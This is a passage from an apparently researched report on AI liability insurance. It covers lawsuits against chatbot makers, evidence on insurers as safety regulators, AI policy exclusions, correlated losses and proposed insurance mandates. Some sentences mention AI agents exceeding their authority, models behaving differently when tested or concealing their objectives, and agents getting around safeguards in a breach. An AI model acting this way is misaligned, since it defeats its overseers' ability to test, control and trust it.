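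Other pressures came at the same time, which weakens the case for crediting the threat of damages alone. The Los Angeles Times article *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the lawsuits led to more scrutiny from parents, child-safety groups and legislators. Meta, which was not a defendant, also announced parental controls for its AI characters that October, after critical news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits may still influence developers partly through publicity, and the complaints gave journalists and legislators detailed accounts of what the chatbots had told teenagers.

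The changes are also weak evidence that the products became safer. A parental control helps only if parents switch it on, and teenagers can lie about their age. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would need to compare how often chatbots gave dangerous answers before and after each change, both at companies that had been sued and at similar companies that had not. The companies hold most of this data, and each new lawsuit gives them another reason to keep it private.

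## When does insurance reduce harm instead of encouraging risk?

An insurer can ask for a developer's test results before agreeing to cover it, whereas a court usually sees them only after an accident. If the results are bad, the insurer can charge more or refuse coverage. Insurance reduces harm only if this pressure prevents more accidents than moral hazard causes.

### The insurer's tools

Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money, and safer policyholders let it charge less than its rivals. Insurers therefore have a reason to prevent accidents, even though nobody would buy insurance against a danger that had disappeared. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers are better than governments at collecting and using some kinds of safety information, and could sometimes encourage care better. In a shorter version of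 the article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, they add that governments do not pay regulators for performance.

The table below uses the same accident as the care model. The accident does 100 of harm and has a 15% chance of happening, or 10% if the firm spends 3 on moderate care. The costs include the premium.

| Policy | Firm's cost with no care | Firm's cost with moderate care | Firm's choice |
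|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover for a flat premium of 15 | 15 | 18 | No care |
| Full cover for a premium of 15 or 10, depending on what an inspection finds | 15 | 13 | Moderate care |
| Flat premium of 12, but the firm pays the first 20 of any loss | 15 | 17 | No care |
| Flat premium of 10 if the firm promises moderate care, with a 50% chance that the insurer discovers a broken promise and refuses to pay | 17.5 | 13 | Moderate care |

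Insurance can reduce harm when the insurer inspects a firm before covering it. Without an inspection, the insurer has to charge careful and careless firms the same price, so a firm saves money by taking no care. An AI insurer can attack a developer's model to see how it fails before quoting a price. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that such tests are cheap compared with stress-testing a nuclear power plant. But the developer may replace the model a few months later, and the results may not apply to the new one.

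Risk-based premiums reward the firm for the care that the inspection finds. In the table, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the premium by 5, so the fully insured firm chooses it.

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. With a deductible of 20, moderate care saves the firm only 1 on average. The deductible would have to exceed 60 before moderate care became worthwhile, and a deductible that high would remove most of the firm's insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers make good regulators, argue that a deductible is just an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on how people behave.

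An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks a particular safeguard. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity when someone logs in. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, even if it could not estimate exactly how many accidents this would prevent.

**Monitoring.** After a firm buys a policy, monitoring lets the insurer check whether it has kept up the practices seen at inspection. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. An insurer could similarly track how often an AI developer's agents exceed their instructions, if the developer agreed to share its logs.

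**Claims investigation.** After an accident, the insurer can check whether the policyholder kept its promises and refuse the claim if it did not. In the last row of the table, moderate care is cheaper as long as the insurer catches more than one in five of the firms that break their promise. However, a firm with few assets has less to lose from a refused claim, and the refusal may leave the people the firm injured without compensation.

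Insurers can reduce harm by funding safety research together. Suppose research into safer coding agents would cost $10m and save insurers $40m in claims. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $8m, so it would not fund the research alone, but a group with four-fifths of the market would save $32m. Such research doesn't make policyholders more careful, but the safer product can make up for some of their carelessness.

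### Trout's test

Trout asks first whether firms were already taking too little care for a reason an insurer could correct, and then whether the insurer would have the means and motive to do so. The precaution from the previous section costs $40m a year and halves the 1% yearly chance of a $20bn accident. The table shows how much it would save a strictly liable developer each year.

| Most the developer can lose | No insurance | Full insurance, and the premium reflects the precaution | Full insurance, but the insurer cannot see the precaution |
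|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $10m | $100m | Nothing |
| $20bn | $100m | $100m | Nothing |

Insurance leads the smaller developer to pay for the precaution only if the insurer can observe whether it has been taken. The larger developer would have paid for it anyway, so insurance cannot improve its choice and may make it worse. The smaller developer would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because it would have to pay a premium of about $200m a year to cover a risk that costs its owners only $20m.

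Trout finds little evidence that the biggest AI developers have too few assets for liability to work, but he sees other reasons they might take too little care. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while its rivals share the benefits. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and managers may expect to leave before a rare accident happens.

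Risk-based premiums alone would not correct all of these problems. A developer in a race would have much the same reason to hurry if its premium equalled the damages it already expected to pay. To change the outcome, the insurer would have to fund research or require safeguards. It might do this because it does not care which policyholder wins.

Whether an insurer makes this effort depends on several conditions.

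| | Insurers tend to do more when | Insurers tend to do less when |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | They cover a few large companies | They cover many small customers, each too costly to inspect |
| Risk | A loss could be very large | Harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or the technology changes quickly |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it (a mutual) | It is a public fund that charges everyone the same |
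| Market | One insurer, or a few, will gain most of the benefit | Rivals can take over customers whom it has made safer |

In negligence cases, courts often judge a company's care against what is normal in its industry. A monopoly insurer, which covers the whole industry, might therefore prefer to keep that standard low. It would then help the worst firms catch up without encouraging the best ones to improve.

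Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that harm third parties. Customers do little to prevent these accidents, and people often ignore very small chances of disaster. An insurer can cover small, frequent accidents cheaply at first and adjust its prices as claims come in. It cannot do this with a risk that might bankrupt it, so it has to study the danger in advance. European rules add to this pressure by requiring insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100m receive far more attention than smaller ones.

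This is a good argument that insurers would try hard, but it doesn't show they would succeed. Trout admits that dangers nobody had considered have caught insurers unprepared, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover such accidents, as some already do with AI.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably benefit if lawmakers gave insurers a larger role. He says he finished the research before joining, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative rather than the company. His job there is a reason to check his historical examples against the original studies where these exist.

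### Fires, boilers and cars

Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, and fires became much more costly. According to Trout, the city's fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, taught them how to prevent fires and improved firefighters' equipment. A brick house also protects the neighbours, who don't pay its owner for this. An insurer that covers most of the street has more reason to encourage brick, because it would also have to pay if a fire spread to the neighbours' houses.

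Electric wiring brought a new fire risk in the late 19th century. Fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened in Chicago in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, and its tests helped insurers decide which equipment was safe enough to cover. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money.

Steam boilers exploded often enough in the 19th century to support a specialist insurer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, faulty valves and other known warning signs, and the company spent much of its income on inspections.

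These histories show what insurers did, but not how many fires or explosions they prevented. Boilers also became safer because steel improved and states adopted engineering codes. The brick houses have a close parallel in AI, since an insurer that covers hundreds of businesses using the same model would benefit many times over from one repair to it. Boiler inspection is a weaker precedent for AI, because boilers stayed in use for years and failed in ways inspectors had learned to recognise.

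American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 to study how to prevent crashes and injuries. It now crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout explains that insurers, which together held about 80% of the market, found it easier to organise this work than millions of drivers would have, and that buyers had more reason to trust insurers than manufacturers. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century, but better roads, seat belts, medical care and drink-driving laws also contributed.

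The evidence for some individual ratings is more precise. Matthew Brumbelow, a researcher at the institute, found that cars whose headlights it rated "good" had about 19% fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than cars with "poor" headlights. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the rating measures something useful. An insurers' institute for AI could test a model once and share the results with everyone who buys it. But a model, unlike a car, might behave differently because it is being tested, and Anthropic has warned that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

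### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Petrol stations provide better evidence. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1m of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that paid for leaks and charged every owner the same small fee, however likely the tank was to leak. Such funds typically charged $100 a year per tank. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

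Private insurers gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. In 2004, one large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the discount for a double-walled tank was worth more than $5,300 in present value. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one, so a station replacing a tank could save money by choosing it.

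Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards forced owners to improve or close old tanks. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was 27% lower, and 23% lower than if it had matched Indiana's percentage fall. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400m in clean-up costs.

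Other explanations fit the data less well. Michigan and Illinois closed almost the same proportion of their sites between 1990 and 2003, so Michigan didn't improve simply by having fewer stations left. Everyone in Michigan had to switch to private insurance, so careful owners could not leave the public fund while careless ones stayed. Owners could have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever someone removed a tank.

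The study shows that private insurance with risk-based premiums worked better than public cover at a flat fee, but not that insured stations had fewer leaks than stations with no insurance would have had. The private insurers could easily check a tank's age and walls, and they knew how these affected leaks. An AI insurer can find out whether a developer monitors its agents, but it has little data on how many accidents monitoring prevents.

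Because a small station may be judgment-proof, insurance can also succeed where fines fail, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*

Texas had the same problem with oil and gas producers, which could go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up their wells. In the early 2000s it required them to buy bonds that guaranteed some of the cleanup money. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019) found that about 6% of producers soon left the market, most of them small and many with poor environmental records. Smaller producers that stayed reduced their output by about 4% on average, and environmental damage fell. The largest producers, which already had enough to lose, hardly changed what they did, as expected from the table in the discussion of Trout's test.

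Some of this improvement came from careless producers leaving the industry, not from insurers teaching producers to drill more safely. A company that sells a bond can also usually recover its payouts from the producer, so bonds create less moral hazard than ordinary insurance. A similar rule for AI would affect start-ups far more than Alphabet or Microsoft. It might force out careless start-ups, but also careful ones that could not afford the cover.

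Trout contrasts the tank and drilling results with studies of insurance for routine industrial pollution, which found that insured firms either did worse or improved only slightly. He takes this as a sign that insurance works best for rare, severe losses. But the average leak in the Michigan tank study cost $125,000 to clean up, far below his $100m threshold for a large accident, so the study is better evidence for risk-based premiums than for his claim about catastrophes.

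### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, so it is probably the closest existing market to AI insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) use cyber insurance's record to argue that insurers are unlikely to make AI developers much safer.

Some argue that cyber insurers had too little data to tell which precautions worked, because companies kept many incidents private and attackers changed their methods once defences improved. Insurers therefore relied heavily on questionnaires and on simple facts such as a customer's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might see little change in its premium.

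Competition made it harder for insurers to demand better security, because an insurer that required expensive changes could lose the customer to one that charged less and asked fewer questions. Insurers were most tempted to loosen their requirements in years when they were competing hard to grow. After ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020, they raised premiums and tightened requirements, but they could not count on keeping those requirements when competition returned.

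Some insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. They provided lawyers, who hired the technical investigators so that the findings might stay out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) and found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements. This could reduce the insurer's payout in a lawsuit but leave the company vulnerable to another attack.

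Trout accepts much of this history but thinks the market has improved. Many insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Cyber insurance has become profitable, which Trout takes as evidence that insurers can price the overall risk reasonably well.

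An insurer's profit is weak evidence that insurance makes customers safer. Suppose 100 companies each pay a premium of $120,000, and ten careless ones cause all $10m of claims. The insurer makes $2m before its other costs, even though no company can lower its premium by improving its security. Trout argues that such simple prices can still discourage companies from taking on too much risky business, because a company pays more as it grows. An AI developer might release an agent to fewer customers to reduce its premium, but would have no extra reason to make the agent safer.

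An AI insurer would face the same lack of data as cyber insurers, and a technology that changes just as quickly. Accidents might be easier to manage than cyberattacks, since there may be no intelligent opponent looking for a way around each new safeguard. The insurer can also run thousands of tests on a model before insuring it. But the Hugging Face breach shows that an AI accident can itself be a cyberattack, carried out by agents that look for ways around safeguards.

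The legal problem is likely to carry over unless the law changes. Trout expects mandatory incident disclosure to help, because an insurer gains less from hiding a report if the company has to publish the main facts anyway. He also recommends strict liability for some catastrophes, so that developers would not benefit when a missing report makes negligence harder to prove.

### Do insurers really regulate?

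Ben-Shahar and Logue give many examples of insurers making their customers safer. Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers are mostly limiting the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose an industry would have 10 accidents a year without insurance and 15 if everyone had insurance and became careless, and that inspections and risk-based premiums reduce the number to 12. Ben-Shahar and Logue could credit insurers with preventing three accidents, while Abraham and Schwarcz could blame insurance for the two extra accidents that remain.

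The Michigan study measures something like the fall from 15 to 12, so it does not settle the disagreement. Boomhower's study is more useful because many of the Texas producers previously had no bond. It supports the view that compulsory cover can reduce harm below the uninsured level, at least where small firms could otherwise avoid paying their debts.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers gain enough from making customers safer. An insurer might spend $1m helping a developer contain its AI agents, then lose the developer the next year to a rival that charges less because the agents are now safer. They accept that specialist insurers can do better. A mutual insurer has less of this problem because the policyholders who own it also benefit from fewer accidents.

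Much of the other evidence describes what insurers do without measuring its effect. Baker and Swedloff, for example, describe insurers' activities in five areas, including cars, guns and medical mistakes, to prepare for further research. Some of these studies are discouraging. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that the insurers of company directors often did little to prevent corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims concentrated on helping them avoid lawsuits, not on making workplaces fairer.

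Many of the successes involve insurance for physical damage, such as a burnt house or an exploded boiler. The insurer has to pay regardless of who was at fault, so the surest way to reduce its costs is to prevent the damage. In the failures, the insurer could often save money by making a claim harder to prove. Fuel tank insurance is an exception among the successes because it covered liability as well as clean-up, but leaks were hard to hide and owners had to report them.

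AI developers would mostly buy liability insurance, so the discouraging examples are a serious warning for them. A business that insures its own systems against damage by an AI agent is more like the factory with a boiler. Its insurer pays for the damage regardless of who was careless, and suppressing a report would only make the next accident harder to prevent.

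## Can frontier developers be insured, and should they have to be?

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI accident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Smaller accidents are easier to insure, and many businesses already have some coverage for them without knowing it.

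### Cover hidden in ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI. If a company's chatbot libels someone, the company's general liability policy may pay, because it covers libel without specifying who or what must write it. Insurers call this silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, attributes the same figure to the broker Aon. This is probably the same estimate, because an Aon executive co-wrote AIUC's report. Both firms earn money when customers buy specialist AI policies.

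Silent cover gives a business little reason to be careful. An insurer that never asks about AI charges the same premium whether or not the customer tests its agents. The cover may also fail when the customer needs it. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. (CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, funded the study.)

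In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, made available three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each one removes from coverage.

| Exclusion | What the policy no longer covers if generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
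| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or finished work |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That averages about 48 per state, and a national insurer can be counted dozens of times. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

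Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a lawsuit just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes excluding AI from insurance policies. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, told leading insurers in a letter that doing so would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look for other insurers. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, made a similar complaint about broad exclusions. Marsh negotiates for customers, who prefer wide cover without a price increase.

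Excluding AI accidents from a policy removes moral hazard, because the customer pays for them, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect. CSIS proposes requiring insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring for cyber risks in 2019. Insurers that chose to cover AI would then have a reason to ask customers about the risk and charge for it.

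### Specialist policies and the size of the gap

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has sold them since 2018. It agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulations. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers companies sued over their use of generative AI. AIUC insures customers whose AI agents meet its own standard, AIUC-1. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the cyber insurer Cowbell will start selling small and medium-sized businesses a policy in January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority.

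These policies have gaps too. Some cover only a model the customer has declared, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

The amounts these policies pay are small compared with the losses that insurers talk about.

| | Amount | Who gives the figure | Does that source sell or arrange insurance? |
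|---|---|---|---|
| Most that Armilla pays one customer | $25m | CSIS | No |
| Most that AIUC pays one customer | $50m | CSIS | No |
| Most that Munich Re's AI policy pays | $50m | Munich Re | Yes |
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks | Up to $300m | Unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times in October 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn | Anthropic | No |
| Direct losses from one severe AI event | About $100bn | AIUC and its co-authors | Yes, in part |
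| Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies | Tens or hundreds of billions | Specialist AI insurers | Yes |

The last two figures come largely from firms that gain if developers feel underinsured. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the $100bn is a scenario rather than a forecast. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

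Anthropic's settlement is firmer evidence, because the company agreed to pay it. In 2025 Semafor relayed a report that Anthropic would pay part of it from its own funds, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms that insurance did not cover all of it.

A developer with little insurance may still be able to pay its victims. Before its shares were listed, Anthropic had $131bn on hand, according to thezvi, but it had also committed to spend about $800bn on computing. A company this rich may buy a small policy mainly to show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined its risks.

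A frontier developer's customers may need insurance more than the developer does. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A business that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5m because of a faulty agent would have to bear or insure the other $4.8m.

### Why the risk is hard to price

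A premium has to cover the insurer's expected claims, its running costs, and a return on the capital its owners set aside for bad years, but nobody knows what claims to expect from frontier AI.

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a $20bn accident. Even if each had a 14% chance of such an accident every year, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had one. This loss history therefore fits expected claims close to zero, but it cannot rule out expected claims of $2.8bn a year per developer.

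Smaller losses have happened, and CSIS's examples range from C$812, over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. CSIS treats these as one kind of failure, in which a system confidently produces false content, but Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. Sorting claims by type would make the averages more meaningful, but each would be based on even fewer claims. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data.

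Because developers release new models often, Weil would insure a developer's whole business for a year at a time. The insurer would re-examine the business after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. This would keep the policy up to date, but the insurer would still have no claims record for the new model.

Insurers cannot always examine a model directly. Ed Pocock, writing for the reinsurance broker Gallagher, notes that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users, so many of the experts insurers rely on could not use it.

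Specialist insurers often set prices by testing AI systems on simulated tasks and counting the errors, but they have not yet shown that these test scores predict claims. Suppose that each year 4% of customers with bad scores make a claim and 2% of those with good scores do. An insurer would need about 1,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year at the 5% significance level. A company that insures thousands of small businesses could eventually run this comparison, but an insurer whose customers are five frontier developers could not.

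### A thousand claims at once

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1m claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10m a year. If the claims are independent, $19m is enough to cover them in 99.5% of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model. The model has a 1% chance of a fault that hits everyone, and otherwise nobody claims. The insurer still pays $10m a year on average, but it needs $1bn available to meet the same 99.5% standard.

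If the owners want a 10% return on their capital, the total premium P, ignoring running costs, is

P = L + 0.1 × (K − P)

where L is expected claims and K is the amount the insurer must have available. The owners provide whatever the premiums do not.

| | Independent claims | All claims arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10m | $10m |
| Money the insurer must have available | $19m | $1bn |
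| Capital from the owners | $8.2m | $900m |
| Premium per customer | About $10,800 | $100,000 |

The insurer needs 110 times as much capital and has to charge each customer about nine times as much, although no customer has become riskier. Few businesses would pay $100,000 to insure an expected loss of $10,000. A lower limit on each policy would make the insurance affordable but leave customers without cover for most of a large loss.

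The 99.5% standard can also leave out rarer faults. If the chance of the shared fault were 0.4% instead of 1%, the insurer would meet the standard without holding any capital for it. Its policies would look cheap and well backed, but the insurer would go bankrupt if the fault occurred.

Cyber insurers also face correlated losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine points to near misses involving cloud services such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Insurers can limit how many of their customers depend on one supplier, and a large reinsurer can pool AI risks with hurricane and earthquake risks, since these disasters are unlikely to strike in the same year as a model failure. These methods would help less if most businesses used the same few models, a concern that Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, raised in a report it wrote with Armilla.

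### When the insurer is also the evaluator

Weil's argument that insurers would be honest evaluators depends on who pays the claims. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and prices policies for other insurers. Such an agent can pass most of the losses to those insurers while keeping its fees.

Suppose an agent charges a customer $50,000 for a safety assessment and earns a 15% commission on a policy with a $1m premium. The assessment shows that the customer will probably cause $1.5m of claims. If the agent approves the customer, it earns $200,000, while the insurers behind it receive $850,000 and expect to lose $650,000. The agent would turn the customer away only if it had to bear more than about 31% of that loss. The agent also has a reputation with those insurers to protect, but they may not be able to tell from one bad year whether it was careless or unlucky.

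AIUC helps write the standard that its customers must meet to get cover. This could produce better checks than an evaluator with nothing at stake would make, and outside evaluators test the customers' agents every quarter. But AIUC's policies pay at most $50m. A $20bn accident would cost the insurers no more than a $50m one, so they have little reason to look for signs of the larger danger. A certificate could therefore be a reliable guide to everyday mistakes while giving very little information about the risk of catastrophe.

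Customers may also hesitate to tell an insurer about faults that it could later use to refuse a claim. The White House adviser David Sacks has suggested using the threat of refusal deliberately. He proposed that insurers could sometimes deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability, if someone had reported a safety problem internally under the White House accord.

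Executives would then have a personal reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. An insurer could weaken the second incentive by denying cover only if executives had ignored a reported problem or the company had no working reporting system.

### Who would pay under each proposal

Weil, Trout and CSIS all want insurance to cover larger AI accidents than it does now. Their plans could be combined because each deals with losses of a different size.

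| Proposal | Who pays | What it covers | What could change | What remains uninsurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's mandatory liability cover | The developer, through its premiums, and its insurer up to a limit | Harm to others that private insurers can afford to pay for | The developer takes care to lower its premium | Losses above the limit |
| Trout's narrow mandate | A few large developers, through a specialised insurer or a mutual | Catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude | The insurer sets standards and funds safety research | Losses above the insurer's capital |
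| Shared liability, modelled on nuclear power | Every frontier developer, after an accident at any of them | Losses above the responsible developer's own cover | Developers put pressure on careless rivals | Losses above what the industry can pay |
| CSIS's public backstop | The developer, then the industry, then taxpayers | Catastrophes that meet a legal definition | Private insurers offer more cover below the backstop | Losses above any public limit, and harm that money cannot repair |

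### Weil's mandatory liability cover

Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance, much as most American states do with drivers. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, while insurers would judge which developers were safe. Developers would get no legal immunity in return.

How much insurance encourages precaution depends heavily on the amount of cover. In the earlier example, a $40m precaution halved the 1% yearly chance of a $20bn accident, but a strictly liable start-up worth $2bn saved only $10m by taking it. If the start-up had to carry $10bn of cover, the precaution would also lower its insurer's expected claims by $50m. An insurer that could see the precaution could reduce the premium by that much, and the start-up would then pay for the precaution. With $5bn of cover, the start-up would save $25m on the premium and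 $10m through its own assets, a total of $35m, which is less than the precaution costs. With the $300m of cover that OpenAI reportedly bought, the precaution would reduce expected claims by only $1.5m.

Critics doubt that an insurer could set a reliable price. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and that insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history. According to CSIS, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

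For safety, the difference between developers' premiums matters more than how high premiums are overall. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $200m without good containment and $100m with it. An insurer that charged $500m and $400m would be overcharging, but the developer would still save $100m by improving containment. If the insurer instead charged every developer $150m, its price would be right on average, but improving containment would not lower anyone's premium. Weil's best argument is therefore that insurers would charge developers more if they could not examine them, which would reward openness even before anyone knew the exact risk.

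Weil's plan is weaker for extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no reason to include losses beyond what it could pay in its price. Weil accepts this. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and would make them liable for false ones, and he would leave the extreme risks to public oversight.

### Trout's specialised insurer

Trout argues almost the reverse, that a mandate should cover catastrophes, not routine accidents. He thinks a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate is worse than one that makes a few major developers buy a lot of cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He wants a single specialised insurer to cover the whole industry, ideally a mutual owned by the developers.

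He would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reportedly considered setting one up. A captive's money comes from the developer, so no outsider would lose money by approving a dangerous model. A captive also adds nothing to what victims could recover, unless the rules made the parent set aside money it would otherwise have spent.

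A mutual could reduce the capital the industry needs. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of a $20bn accident. To meet the 99.5% standard separately, each would need $20bn available, or $100bn in total. Together they would need only $20bn, because the chance of two such accidents in one year is about 0.1%. Anthropic or Alphabet could afford the $4bn contribution, though most start-ups could not. But if all five developers used the same flawed safety method, several accidents could happen together and the saving would disappear.

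The members would also have to supervise one another. If they shared every loss equally, one member's $40m precaution would save the mutual $100m a year but save that member only $20m. The member would not volunteer to take it. The other four would gain $80m between them, so they would have good reason to require it or to charge the member more for refusing. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, expects a mutual to enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. (Dattani co-founded AIUC.)

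The members of a mutual would still be competitors. They might agree to be lenient with one another or use strict standards to keep a new rival out, and sharing details of unreleased models could raise antitrust concerns. If the mutual were the only insurer, a developer it treated unfairly could not get coverage elsewhere. A regulator could hear appeals and require the mutual to admit any developer that met its published standards.

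### Sharing the bill after an accident

American nuclear operators share liability for accidents without paying the whole amount in advance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each reactor operator buys private insurance. If damages from an accident exceed that coverage, every operator has to contribute, whoever was at fault. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for frontier developers, which would make more money available to pay a judgment and give each company a financial interest in its rivals' precautions.

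AIUC and its co-authors sketched an AI version of the US nuclear insurance scheme, with about $500m of private cover for each developer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund had to raise $25bn after an accident, each of five developers would owe $5bn. The same amount split across the roughly one hundred American reactors would be $250m each. Having fewer members makes it easier for AI developers to watch one another, but if one failed to pay, the shortfall would be much larger.

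A serious accident could also damage every developer's sales and share price just when they had to pay into the fund. The fund could ask for some of the money in advance or require bank guarantees. Like a mutual, it would still have a free-riding problem, because a careless developer would pay only part of the loss it caused. Weil's plan should therefore keep the responsible developer liable for as much of the loss as it can pay, with its rivals covering only the remainder.

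Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI accidents, because each one happens at a known site. A fault in one AI model could harm thousands of businesses through software from many suppliers, and lawyers could argue for years about whether it counted as one event. The drug company Merck spent years in a $1.4bn dispute over whether its insurers could refuse to pay for damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack by calling it an act of war. CSIS wants a law, passed before anyone has to make a claim, that defines an AI catastrophe and names the official who decides whether one has happened.

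### Does a public backstop subsidise risk?

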